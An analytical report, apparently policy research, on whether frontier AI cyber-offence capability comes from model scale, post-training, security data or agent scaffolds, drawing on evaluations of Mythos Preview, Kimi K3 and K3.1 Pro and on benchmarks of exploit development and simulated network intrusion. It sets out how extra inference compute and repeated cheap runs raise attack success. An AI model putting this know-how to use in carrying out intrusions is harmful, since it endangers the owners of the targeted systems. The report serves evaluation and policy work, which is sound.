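# Model scale or specialised systems: how frontier cyber capability is reached, and whether lagging nations can catch up

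## The dispute and the terms it needs

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find flaws in software, turn them into working attacks and carry an intrusion through a network. For decades it depended on a small number of skilled people. Large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text and code, now do a growing share of this work. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too capable at this work for general release. People disagree about how anyone else might reach the same level.

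One account holds that frontier cyber capability comes from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, which in turn depend on the best chips and the most computing power. On this view, whoever builds the best general-purpose model also has the best model for cyberattacks. Anthropic's description of its own model fits this account. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the company did not explicitly train the model for these skills, which emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

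The rival account comes from 360 Security Technology, a Chinese security company that claimed in June 2026 to have matched Mythos with weaker models. *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Zhou Hongyi, estimated that Chinese models were 20 to 30 per cent behind in base capability and argued that China could not wait for them to catch up. His company instead built an agent system, in which one or more models work through a scaffold. The scaffold is the software that supplies tools, memory, instructions and checks. Security expertise and databases of known flaws are meant to close the rest of the gap. Zhou likened the American approach to cultivating a genius hacker and his own to organising a professional team.

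The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Zhou grants that his models are weaker and claims only that something else can compensate. Anthropic explains where one model's skill came from, which leaves open whether the same skill can be reached another way. Anthropic's researchers also didn't use the model alone. Carlini and colleagues describe a simple scaffold in which the model ranks a project's files by how likely they are to contain flaws, separate copies then search different files, and a last copy checks the resulting reports. Every result in the field comes from some mixture of model, computation, training and organisation. The open question is how far more of one can make up for less of another, and the answer matters for policy. Controls on chips and on access to models will hold followers back for as long as the controls last if nothing can replace a frontier model, but will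 delay them only briefly if expertise and organised agents can easily do so.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It is a general-purpose model, as opposed to a specialised model, which a developer trains or adapts mainly for security work. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic was more worried by the model's skill at building working attacks, which *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives as one of the main reasons for the restricted release. The model could turn flaws into the components of an attack and join these into a complete chain.

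Anthropic had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and instead gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could search and repair their own code before comparable models spread. It hoped eventually to release models of this class once safeguards could block their most dangerous outputs. Two months later, it was adding about 150 organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

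Published results cover two versions of Mythos Preview. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes an early internal version from the stronger one that Glasswing members received in April. Some testers measured only the early version, and comparisons based on it make the model look closer to its rivals than the April version was.

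### Three stages of an attack

Suppose a public library has a kiosk where readers type their names. The programmer set aside room for 64 letters and forgot to check the length of each name. Noticing this mistake is vulnerability discovery. A reader who typed a longer name would probably only crash the kiosk.

Exploit development turns that mistake into something useful to an attacker. The strongest common result is arbitrary code execution, meaning the attacker can run any code on the target. Getting from a crash to code execution is hard, partly because modern systems shuffle the layout of their memory so that an attacker cannot predict where anything is. Even a successful exploit gives the attacker control of only a kiosk. The borrowers' records sit on another machine, and reaching them takes operations across a network: learning what else is connected, obtaining a staff password, and moving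 from machine to machine while keeping track of what has already failed.

Skill at one stage does not guarantee skill at the next. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model that preceded Mythos Preview, sent 112 flaws to the makers of the Firefox browser, all of them real. Yet it turned the flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview is a stronger model, but it also failed to produce a working exploit for a memory flaw it found in a program that isolates a cloud provider's customers from one another.

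Part of the reason is that a flaw may not be exploitable in practice. *FrontierCyber*, from Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI models, points out that the faulty code may not run in the configuration people use, or that an attacker's input may never reach it. Finding a flaw and exploiting it also take different skills. A model can often spot a flaw by reading source code. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) explains that to exploit one, the model must reason about how the program arranges its memory while running, build up control in small steps and get past several layers of defence.

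Networks are also difficult because a model has to sustain a long plan. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models commonly do well on single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they must sequence those tasks or recover from their own errors. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, found a similar pattern. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on short, self-contained tasks, but only with the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. AISI treats the network comparison as the weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and it cannot tell whether a stalled model lacked security skill or the ability to sustain a plan.

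Exploit development can also help discovery, because a model that can write an exploit can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raised few false alarms. But the two stages are still separate. 360 supported its claim with a count of flaws found, which is evidence about discovery, while Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because of exploit development. Even a fully verified count would therefore not settle whether the two systems are equivalent.

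### Four meanings of "scaling"

People who say that cyber capability comes from scale may have any of four things in mind.

In its most literal sense, "scaling" means building a larger base model, the model produced by the first, broad phase of training, called pre-training. Developers enlarge it by adding parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), data and computation. This was the usual meaning of the term for most of the field's history.

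Post-training comes after pretraining and shapes the model's skills and behaviour. In much of it, the model attempts tasks with checkable answers, and the developer reinforces whatever worked. A developer can use far more computation in this phase without changing the model's size. The tasks may be general, or they may come from security work, in which case the model starts to resemble a specialised one.

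Scaling can also happen after training, by increasing inference compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task. Testers usually measure it in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* limited each run on a simulated network to 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress when it reached the limit. The same model can therefore look weak or strong depending on how many tokens testers allow it.

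The last meaning is better general coding ability, whatever its source. The improvement may come from a larger base model, more post-training or someone else's work. A developer can build on others' work by starting from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, or by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview fits this meaning. Anthropic attributes the model's cyber capability to code, reasoning and autonomy, which does not by itself show that size was decisive. "Coding ability" has to be understood broadly here. In *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), models tuned specifically for software engineering reproduced at most 2 per cent of known security flaws, well below the general models of the time.

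The distinction matters most for chips. The United States has tightened controls on exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. The Straits Times reports that the controls have kept Chinese models from catching up, although the gap has narrowed since 2025. That claim concerns computing power as a whole, but the four kinds of scaling use chips in very different ways. The argument below is an inference from those differences, not the result of a direct test.

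Pre-training is the stage most exposed to a shortage of advanced chips, because it needs a large number of them linked together and working on one job for weeks or months. A developer that cannot assemble them cannot easily compensate by running fewer chips for longer. Post-training usually needs fewer chips at one time, but it requires much more computing when a model has to generate enormous numbers of practice attempts.

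A shortage of inference compute limits how many attempts an actor can make more than whether it can make one at all. At advertised prices, AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run on a simulated network at about $85 for Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2. At that scale, a chip shortage would hardly affect an attacker with one target, but it would constrain a government that wanted to search all the software its country depends on. Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs over a single operating system, OpenBSD, and such a government would have a great many programs to search.

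A follower that gets its coding ability from a downloaded model avoids the chip shortage almost entirely, because someone else has already trained the model. It still needs chips to run the model, and it can only use what others choose to release. Zhou's route does not avoid the shortage, because a team of agents working around the clock uses a lot of inference compute. Relying on organisation instead of a stronger model may therefore shift the demand for chips from training to use.

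### How testers measure cyber capability

Most of the evidence in the dispute comes from a few standard tests. A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model must carry out a multi-step attack. AISI's main range is "The Last Ones". *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) introduces the most finely graded test of exploit development, which uses V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers.

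| Test | What the model receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's narrow tasks | A small, self-contained target; 2.5 million tokens per attempt in the comparisons over time | Retrieving a hidden string, or "flag" |
| The Last Ones | A foothold in a simulated company network; up to 100 million tokens | Number of steps completed out of 32 (about 20 hours' work for an expert) |
| CyberGym | The unpatched source code and a text description of a known flaw | An input that crashes the old version and not the patched one |
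| ExploitBench | V8 source code, a description of the flaw and its patch; 300 turns, defences on | The share of 16 graded capabilities reached, up to arbitrary code execution |
| ExploitGym | Source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw; two hours, defences off in the main comparison | Unauthorised code execution by way of the intended flaw |
| CyScenarioBench | A private simulated organisation modelled on real incidents | Completing the whole scenario |

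AISI's narrow suite has 96 tasks at four levels of difficulty, from those a data analyst might manage to those that need an expert with ten years' experience. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The low token limit keeps results comparable between years but understates what recent models can do. Even with that limit, the best models of spring 2026 solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so the suite can no longer rank them reliably.

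The Last Ones is a range of about 20 machines in four sections of a network. The attacker aims to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, including stealing passwords and moving between machines, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups them into nine milestones. No defenders respond, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI treats a complete solution as evidence about small, weakly defended networks where an attacker is already inside. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", is built around industrial equipment. The early version of Mythos Preview failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

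CyberGym contains 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects. Wang and colleagues can give a model anything from the code alone to the finished patch, and the table uses the standard setting, which lies between the two. The best systems scored around 20 per cent in 2025. Epoch AI now regards the test as essentially saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate strong models. The test also sets a modest goal, which is to trigger a crash. On ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley found that publicly available models routinely triggered crashes but almost never reached arbitrary code execution. A model can therefore score highly on CyberGym with very little ability to build a real attack.

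ExploitBench and ExploitGym both measure exploit development, but their percentages are not comparable. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, all in one heavily defended program, and gives partial credit. ExploitGym has 898 flaws, spread over ordinary applications, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system), and gives no partial credit. Many of the 898 may be impossible, because the benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws allow arbitrary code execution. The midpoint of that range would put a perfect score near 584. The score also depends on what counts as a success. Cheng and colleagues report 157 successes for Mythos Preview through the intended flaw, and 226 captured flags when they include cases in which the model got in some other way. This difference matters to a tester who wants to know whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, though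 it would not matter to an attacker.

CyScenarioBench comes closest to testing a whole intrusion. Its simulated organisations include employees whom the model may have to deceive and monitoring tools that react to its attack. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from inspecting them.

Discovery is the most poorly measured stage. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extends the CyberGym approach to finding, demonstrating and repairing 920 flaws in 139 projects. In the same month, Epoch AI wrote that it knew of no unsaturated test of how well models find flaws in source code. Most claims about discovery therefore rest on counts of real flaws found, which grow with the money spent on searching as well as with the model's skill.

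## Does cyber skill come with general ability?

Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for security work, which suggests that improving a model's general abilities also improves its offensive skill. If the same holds for other models, the way to reach frontier cyber capability is to build or obtain the best general model available, and special security training will add little. A developer that wants a strong coding model without the offensive skill would struggle to build one.

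A close link between cyber skill and general ability is plausible. A programmer debugging a crash has to work out what the program holds in memory, guess the cause, test the guess and revise it if it is wrong. Someone writing an exploit does nearly the same work for a different purpose. Breaking into a network also takes persistence and good record-keeping, as any long task does.

Still, "not explicitly trained" is a loose description. The public code and text that developers collect include reports of flaws, the patches that fixed them and solutions to hacking competitions, and a broad set of coding exercises may include security exercises too. A model could learn a lot about attacks from this material without anyone at the company planning it, and its skill would then depend on security data. Anthropic's statement describes the company's intentions, so it can't rule this out.

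### Progress over time

If cyber skill comes with general ability, the two should rise at about the same pace. To measure cyber skill broadly, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one score, the Cyber-ECI, named after its general Epoch Capabilities Index. No model has taken all of these tests, and they differ greatly in difficulty. Epoch's general index handles the same problem by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test, so that the gap between the two predicts the model's score. Two models that never took the same test can then be placed on the same scale, provided that other models link their tests together. The Cyber-ECI uses a modified form of this method.

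Most of the fifteen tests measure exploit development, including AISI's tasks and ranges, CyberGym, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench. Epoch also used CVE-Bench, in which a model attacks web applications with known flaws, and SCONE-Bench, which contains 405 programs on the Ethereum blockchain that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Only Microsoft's CTI-REALM is explicitly about defence, with the model writing rules for detecting attacks. Epoch took many of the scores from developers' own reports and read others off published charts. It also lowered the maximum score on some tests to allow for faulty or impossible tasks. For example, it set CyberGym's maximum at 95 per cent because about one in twenty of the descriptions is too vague.

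Epoch fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview reached its score about seven months earlier than that line predicts (90 per cent interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months earlier (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the index alone does not firmly separate the two models. Epoch still judges Mythos Preview much better at exploit development, and attributes a lot of its jump to results on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench.

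None of this explains the jump, because the tests come almost entirely from security work. The index measures how fast cyber skill rose, not whether general ability rose as fast. Anthropic's account looks good if Mythos Preview was seven months ahead in everything, but if it was ahead mainly in security, something particular to security probably helped.

AISI's figures allow a rough comparison between cyber skill and general ability. The institute estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. For example, AISI expects Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, to succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which multiplies it by a little under three in a year. In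 February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, which multiplies the horizon by almost six in a year.

Data from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, imply that these horizons doubled every 4.2 months over the same period and at the same reliability. AISI found that its estimate of the cyber doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out any one model from its series, so the two rates are too close to tell apart.

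This match is the best trend evidence for Anthropic's account, but it is only a correlation between two rising trends. Developers may have increased security training at the same time as software training, and models do better on both sets of tasks if they can work unaided. The cyber estimate is also weak at its upper end, since only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Both models were well above the 4.7-month trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were part of a new, faster trend.

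The same rise appears on longer tasks in AISI's simulated networks. On "The Last Ones", Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. The early version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 later finished in 3 of 10 as well. The April version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10. It was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

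With only ten attempts, the difference between three completions and six could be luck, but the "Cooling Tower" result also suggests an improvement. Both results come from successive versions of one model. AISI does not report what Anthropic changed between them, but developers don't normally enlarge a base model between such versions, so further training is the more likely cause. If so, a model's cyber skill can grow noticeably while its size stays the same.

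Later frontier models have gone further. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly reported that the most cyber-capable American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The strongest finished the range in six or seven of every ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. With averages this close to the maximum, a better model has little room to score higher.

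Scores on CyScenarioBench are still well below the maximum. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on it at the end of 2025. By June 2026, the scores collected by Epoch AI were 16.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 36.7 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5. The jump from zero looks more abrupt than the underlying change because the test counts only complete runs. A model that improves steadily at every part of an intrusion will still score zero until it can complete all the parts in a row.

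### Models with similar general scores

Comparing different models at the same date gives a more mixed answer. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMs Fall Short in Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation* describes a test of 50 models that the security company Forescout published in July 2025. The models had to find flaws in short pieces of code and build working exploits. General commercial models did best, ahead of models that criminals had tuned for malicious use.

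That result favours general ability, though the comparison was uneven. Criminals had built some of their tools on publicly available models, so those tools may have lost because the underlying models were weaker. The criminals' tools did beat the 16 ordinary open-source models in the test, all of which performed poorly. The tasks were also too hard for nearly every model of the time, and 93 per cent failed the harder exploit task. Models have since improved so much that the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

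A more recent case, Kimi K3, is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's account. Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, announced this open-weight model in July 2026. It scored close to leading American models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. If cyber skill simply followed general ability, K3 should have come close on cyber tests too.

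K3 trailed the best American models on two cyber tests. On "The Last Ones", NIST reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for those models. The gap was wider on ExploitBench, where The Decoder reports 32.2 per cent for K3 and 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests, so refusals do not explain the difference.

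K3's weak cyber results could still fit the general-ability account if its scores on popular benchmarks overstate its general ability. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain them. A distilled model can come to resemble the stronger model on the kinds of task it copied but remain weaker elsewhere, so the cyber tests may have exposed a weakness that the popular benchmarks missed. American developers may also have given their models more security training, in which case general ability would explain only part of the difference in cyber skill.

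The evidence on K3 doesn't decide between these explanations, but it shows why the claim that cyber skill comes with general ability is hard to test. If a model codes well but attacks badly, anyone can defend the claim by saying that the model's general ability was lower than it looked. Researchers can test the claim only if they choose a measure of general ability before they see the cyber results.

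Irregular's test of K3 gives some support to the view that cyber skill comes with general ability. The company compared K3 with the older Chinese model GLM-5.2 over long sessions. K3 was more consistent at keeping track of the state of its attack, interpreting the output of its tools and recovering from failed approaches. These skills involve little knowledge of security, and a model would also need them to repair a large program or run a long experiment. K3's advantage over GLM-5.2 seems to have come at least partly from these skills.

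### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing security data

Moonshot's next model came closer to an experiment, because post-training increased while the base model stayed the same size. The company announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and, according to Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, released the weights on 5 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, with "substantially larger post-training compute". The extra compute went into reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training, across hundreds of kinds of work at once.

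During this training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the rise to security-related content in the data for mid-training, a phase between pre-training and the final shaping of the model, and to some security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the training of the public version but kept the general coding tasks. It also kept a version trained with the security material to measure the difference.

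The measure was an internal benchmark of exploit development that uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel and Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution with the software's defences switched on. Colville reports the older K3's score on the same benchmark.

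| Version | Post-training compute | Tasks solved | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Original amount | 33% | About 1 to 2 |
| K3.1 Pro, security data kept | Much larger | 90.5% | About 9.5 to 1 |
| K3.1 Pro, security data removed (released version) | Much larger | 81.0% | About 4.3 to 1 |

Removing the security data lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, but the released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as K3. With the data included, the gain over K3 would have been 57.5 points, so removing it eliminated about a sixth of the gain.

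Percentage points understate the effect of the removal, because scores near the maximum have little room to rise. The released model fails 19 per cent of tasks, exactly twice the other version's 9.5 per cent. In log-odds, which correct for this crowding near the maximum, the removal took away about 27 per cent of the gain. Most of the improvement remained by either measure.

The same figures also make the released model look more reliable than it is. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts works, so a score of 81 per cent could reflect a success rate of little more than 42 per cent on a single attempt, if the attempts are independent. The difference may not matter to an attacker who can try repeatedly, but it matters when comparing the 81 per cent with a score from a test that allows one attempt.

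Colville reports that Moonshot attributes the cyber skill that survived filtering to better coding data, which improved the model's other abilities too. Colville concludes that filtering slows gains in cyber capability but doesn't stop them, as long as general coding ability keeps improving. Maier similarly writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, but Moonshot's reinforcement learning did include security tasks. In the version that kept those tasks, cyber skill was only partly "a by-product of general training". The released version is better evidence for Anthropic's account, because it improved so much even though Moonshot had removed the identifiable security material.

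The model's general coding scores rose by much less. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2 per cent against K3's 55.95. This five-point gain is not directly comparable with the 48-point gain on the exploit test, but compounding errors may explain part of the difference. Suppose an exploit takes twenty steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete about 36 per cent of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete about 82 per cent. A small gain in general reliability can therefore produce a much larger gain on a test that counts only complete exploits. Real models can recover from some mistakes, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not an estimate for K3.1 Pro.

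Another possible explanation is that the filter let security knowledge through. Ordinary coding material is full of memory errors, crashes and repairs, and no sharp line separates it from security material. K3.1 Pro also builds on K3, so it presumably inherited whatever K3 learned about attacks in pre-training. Moonshot removed security data only from the later stages of training, so K3.1 Pro is not a test of the strong version of the general-ability claim, which is about a model that has never seen any security data.

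Moonshot also changed several things at once between K3 and K3.1 Pro. It used more computation in post-training, rebuilt much of its training system and says it improved its coding data. The published scores don't show how much each change contributed. Better data may account for most of the improvement, as the company believes, or most of it may have come from the extra post-training, with data of much the same quality.

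Colville reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent AI evaluation company, found K3.1 Pro to be the highest-scoring open-weight model on its own cyber benchmarks. The model refused none of the questions on safety grounds. This makes it hard to dismiss Moonshot's high score as the product of a convenient benchmark. How much removing the data reduced performance is still only Moonshot's claim. When the company announced the model, the Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* noted that nobody had independently verified the results. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison without the unfiltered version.

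Other Chinese developers have tried to reduce their models' offensive skill. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent cut cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it. They quote Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, who considers removing offensive material from training a good but imperfect balance between cost and effectiveness. Moonshot's figures support his view that the method is imperfect. If most of the skill comes from coding ability, a developer that wanted to remove much more of it would have to weaken the coding ability its customers pay for.

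### General ability is not the same as size

K3.1 Pro is stronger evidence than any trend line that cyber skill is tied to general training. Its score more than doubled while the base model stayed the same, which is also evidence against the idea that cyber skill comes from size itself. The two versions of Mythos Preview probably show the same thing on a smaller scale.

Size may still be a precondition. Both of these models are, or appear to be, very large, and a small base model might have gained far less from the same post-training. A developer with a 2.8-trillion-parameter model has already completed the most chip-intensive stage. The K3.1 Pro result is some evidence of what that developer can do next, but much weaker evidence of what a developer that could not afford such a model can do. A large base is not sufficient, since K3 had the same number of parameters and trailed the American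 models by a wide margin.

Outsiders cannot settle the question by plotting cyber scores against training compute, because the companies do not publish the necessary figures. Maier notes that Moonshot disclosed neither the training data nor the amount of computation behind K3.1 Pro, so outsiders cannot put a number on "substantially larger". Without such figures, a high cyber score could come from a larger base model, more post-training or better data. These causes call for different policies, since chip controls would restrict larger base models most and better data least.

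A clean test would start with base models of at least two sizes that a developer had trained on the same data. The developer would then post-train two copies of each, one with security material and one with an equal quantity of ordinary coding tasks instead. Without those replacement tasks, the second copy would have trained less, and part of any drop in its scores would come from that. Testing the strong form of Anthropic's claim would also require removing security material from pre-training.

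The tests should give every version the same scaffold, token limit, number of attempts and software defences. They should use flaws that became public only after training ended, so that no version could have memorised a solution. They should also cover discovery and network operations, since Moonshot's benchmark covers only exploit development. Researchers should choose the measure of general ability in advance, to avoid the problem seen with K3.

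If the versions without security data did almost as well as the others at both sizes, Anthropic's account would be well supported. If they did well only at the larger size, big models would have an advantage in working out attacks from general knowledge, and followers with smaller models would need security data to compensate. Comparing a large and a small model with equal general scores would show whether size has any effect beyond its contribution to general ability.

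Moonshot has already done part of this test by training two versions of one large model that differ mainly in their security data. To complete it, Moonshot would need to repeat the training on a smaller base model and publish how much computation each version used. Outside researchers can do less, but they can download K3 and K3.1 Pro, run both on the same public tests and check whether the 48-point gap holds up outside Moonshot's own benchmark. They could also train K3 further on general coding alone and see how much its exploit scores rise, although few have enough chips to do that with a 2.8-trillion-parameter model.

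## Buying success with more computation per attempt

A follower that cannot train a better model can still use more inference compute on the one it has, by letting it work longer or try more often. How far the extra compute can make up for a weaker model depends mostly on whether that model ever succeeds at the task.

### How extra tokens turn into progress

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) describes two ways to use a token budget. In serial use, the model makes repeated attempts within one long run and can use what it learns from each failure in later attempts. In parallel use, the operator starts several separate runs and keeps any that succeed. These runs can't learn from one another, but a mistake in one doesn't affect the others.

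A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so long runs need a way to condense earlier work. In the main experiments of *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the model summarised the older part of its work whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens. The token budgets count what the model reads as well as what it writes, and the model rereads the current text at every turn, so a 50-million-token run contains far less than 50 million tokens of new work.

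The same paper compared serial and parallel use of computation on five benchmarks outside security. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, splitting a fixed token budget among ten runs raised average success from 42 to 61 per cent. On TerminalBench, where the model works at a computer's command line, splitting raised success only from 66 to 72 per cent, and only when the total budget reached 5 to 10 million tokens. With smaller budgets, each run stopped before making progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and a few did worse. An intrusion is more like command-line work than like answering exam questions, so parallel runs probably help attackers only when each run is long.

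In earlier security tests, models gained little from extra tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which models stopped improving before 1 million tokens on two sets of hacking challenges, Cybench and Intercode. One model often ran out of tokens, but a larger allowance didn't raise its success rate.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending. It rescored completed runs as if they had stopped at 80 cents. Spending beyond that point typically paid for longer exploration, more commands and more chances to recover from mistakes. Extra spending brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive exercise in which the agent had to investigate records of an attack, since looking at more records helps little if they are the wrong ones.

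### The AISI and Irregular study

AISI and Irregular tested larger budgets on their own private security tasks and published the results in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). They compared frontier models released before November 2025 with models released that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each consisting of one action and its response. Both used some form of summarising to keep long runs going.

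The newer models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allowed, while the older ones gained less. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The study plots success rates as curves and doesn't list a rate for each budget. Its example of a model whose success rate rises from 5 per cent at 2 million tokens to 30 per cent at 50 million is hypothetical.

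The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds three points, going from 2 million to 50 million tokens adds about 14 points, and adding another 14 requires a budget of 1.25 billion. The gains don't stop at a particular budget, but each further gain takes many more tokens.

Individual runs were cheap. At AISI's limit, the average run cost about $10 and none reached $60, while a few of Irregular's hardest tasks approached $100. Irregular proposes judging spending by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On difficult tasks, this cost first fell as the budget grew, because more runs had time to finish. It later rose, because the extra tokens went to runs where the model had already made a fatal mistake or was following a useless idea. An operator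 who wants to save money would stop each run near the budget where cost per success is lowest and start a new one.

In AISI's later work, one recent model had an 80 per cent time horizon of about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. AISI estimates that the same increase raises the horizon at the current frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. Over the past year, the frontier trend was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget.

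Giving everyone more compute widens the gap between leaders and followers. A follower can narrow it only by using more compute than the leader on the same task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* helps to explain why the gap widens. On 71 of AISI's narrow tasks, newer models solved more of the hard ones, succeeded more consistently, and used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve.

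Evidence from outside security suggests how much extra inference compute a lagging developer may need to make up for less training compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares models on a test of difficult science questions. A model with a tenth of the training compute needed roughly 14 times as many tokens to match the larger model's score (about 1.6 million versus 111,000). MIRI also found a limit for each level of training, beyond which more inference compute didn't improve results.

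### The curves on "The Last Ones"

AISI found that the longer a task would take a human expert, the more tokens an agent needed, even in its most efficient successful run. A task that takes a person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour's task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. "The Last Ones", which would take an expert about 20 hours, fits this pattern, since no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten runs of 10 million tokens would have produced no complete attack, although together they would have used as many tokens as one run of 100 million.

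Three of the five models, GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, levelled off at a low level and seemed unable to get past some obstacle. AISI tested two versions of the fifth model, Mythos Preview. The older version was still improving at the limit, while the newer one had levelled off with most of the attack complete, so the newer one seems to have reached its plateau sooner.

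The gains before a plateau can be large. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, cites an improvement of up to 59 per cent when AISI raised the token budget on its ranges from 10 million to 100 million. But once a model's performance levels off at a low level, longer runs no longer help. Its operator can still start new runs and hope that one goes better by chance.

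### What a run costs

Starting again is attractive when runs are cheap, and prices differ enormously. AISI calculated the cost of a 100-million-token run on its ranges.

| Model | Cost of one run | Runs for $85 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | About $85 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 (estimate) | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 71 |

These are the list prices that developers advertise for their own services. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. List prices also include the seller's profit or loss, and they can change suddenly.

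Cheaper models save money on tasks they can already do. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. These comparisons exclude tasks that either model sometimes failed, which are the tasks where an operator would need retries.

### What 71 attempts are worth

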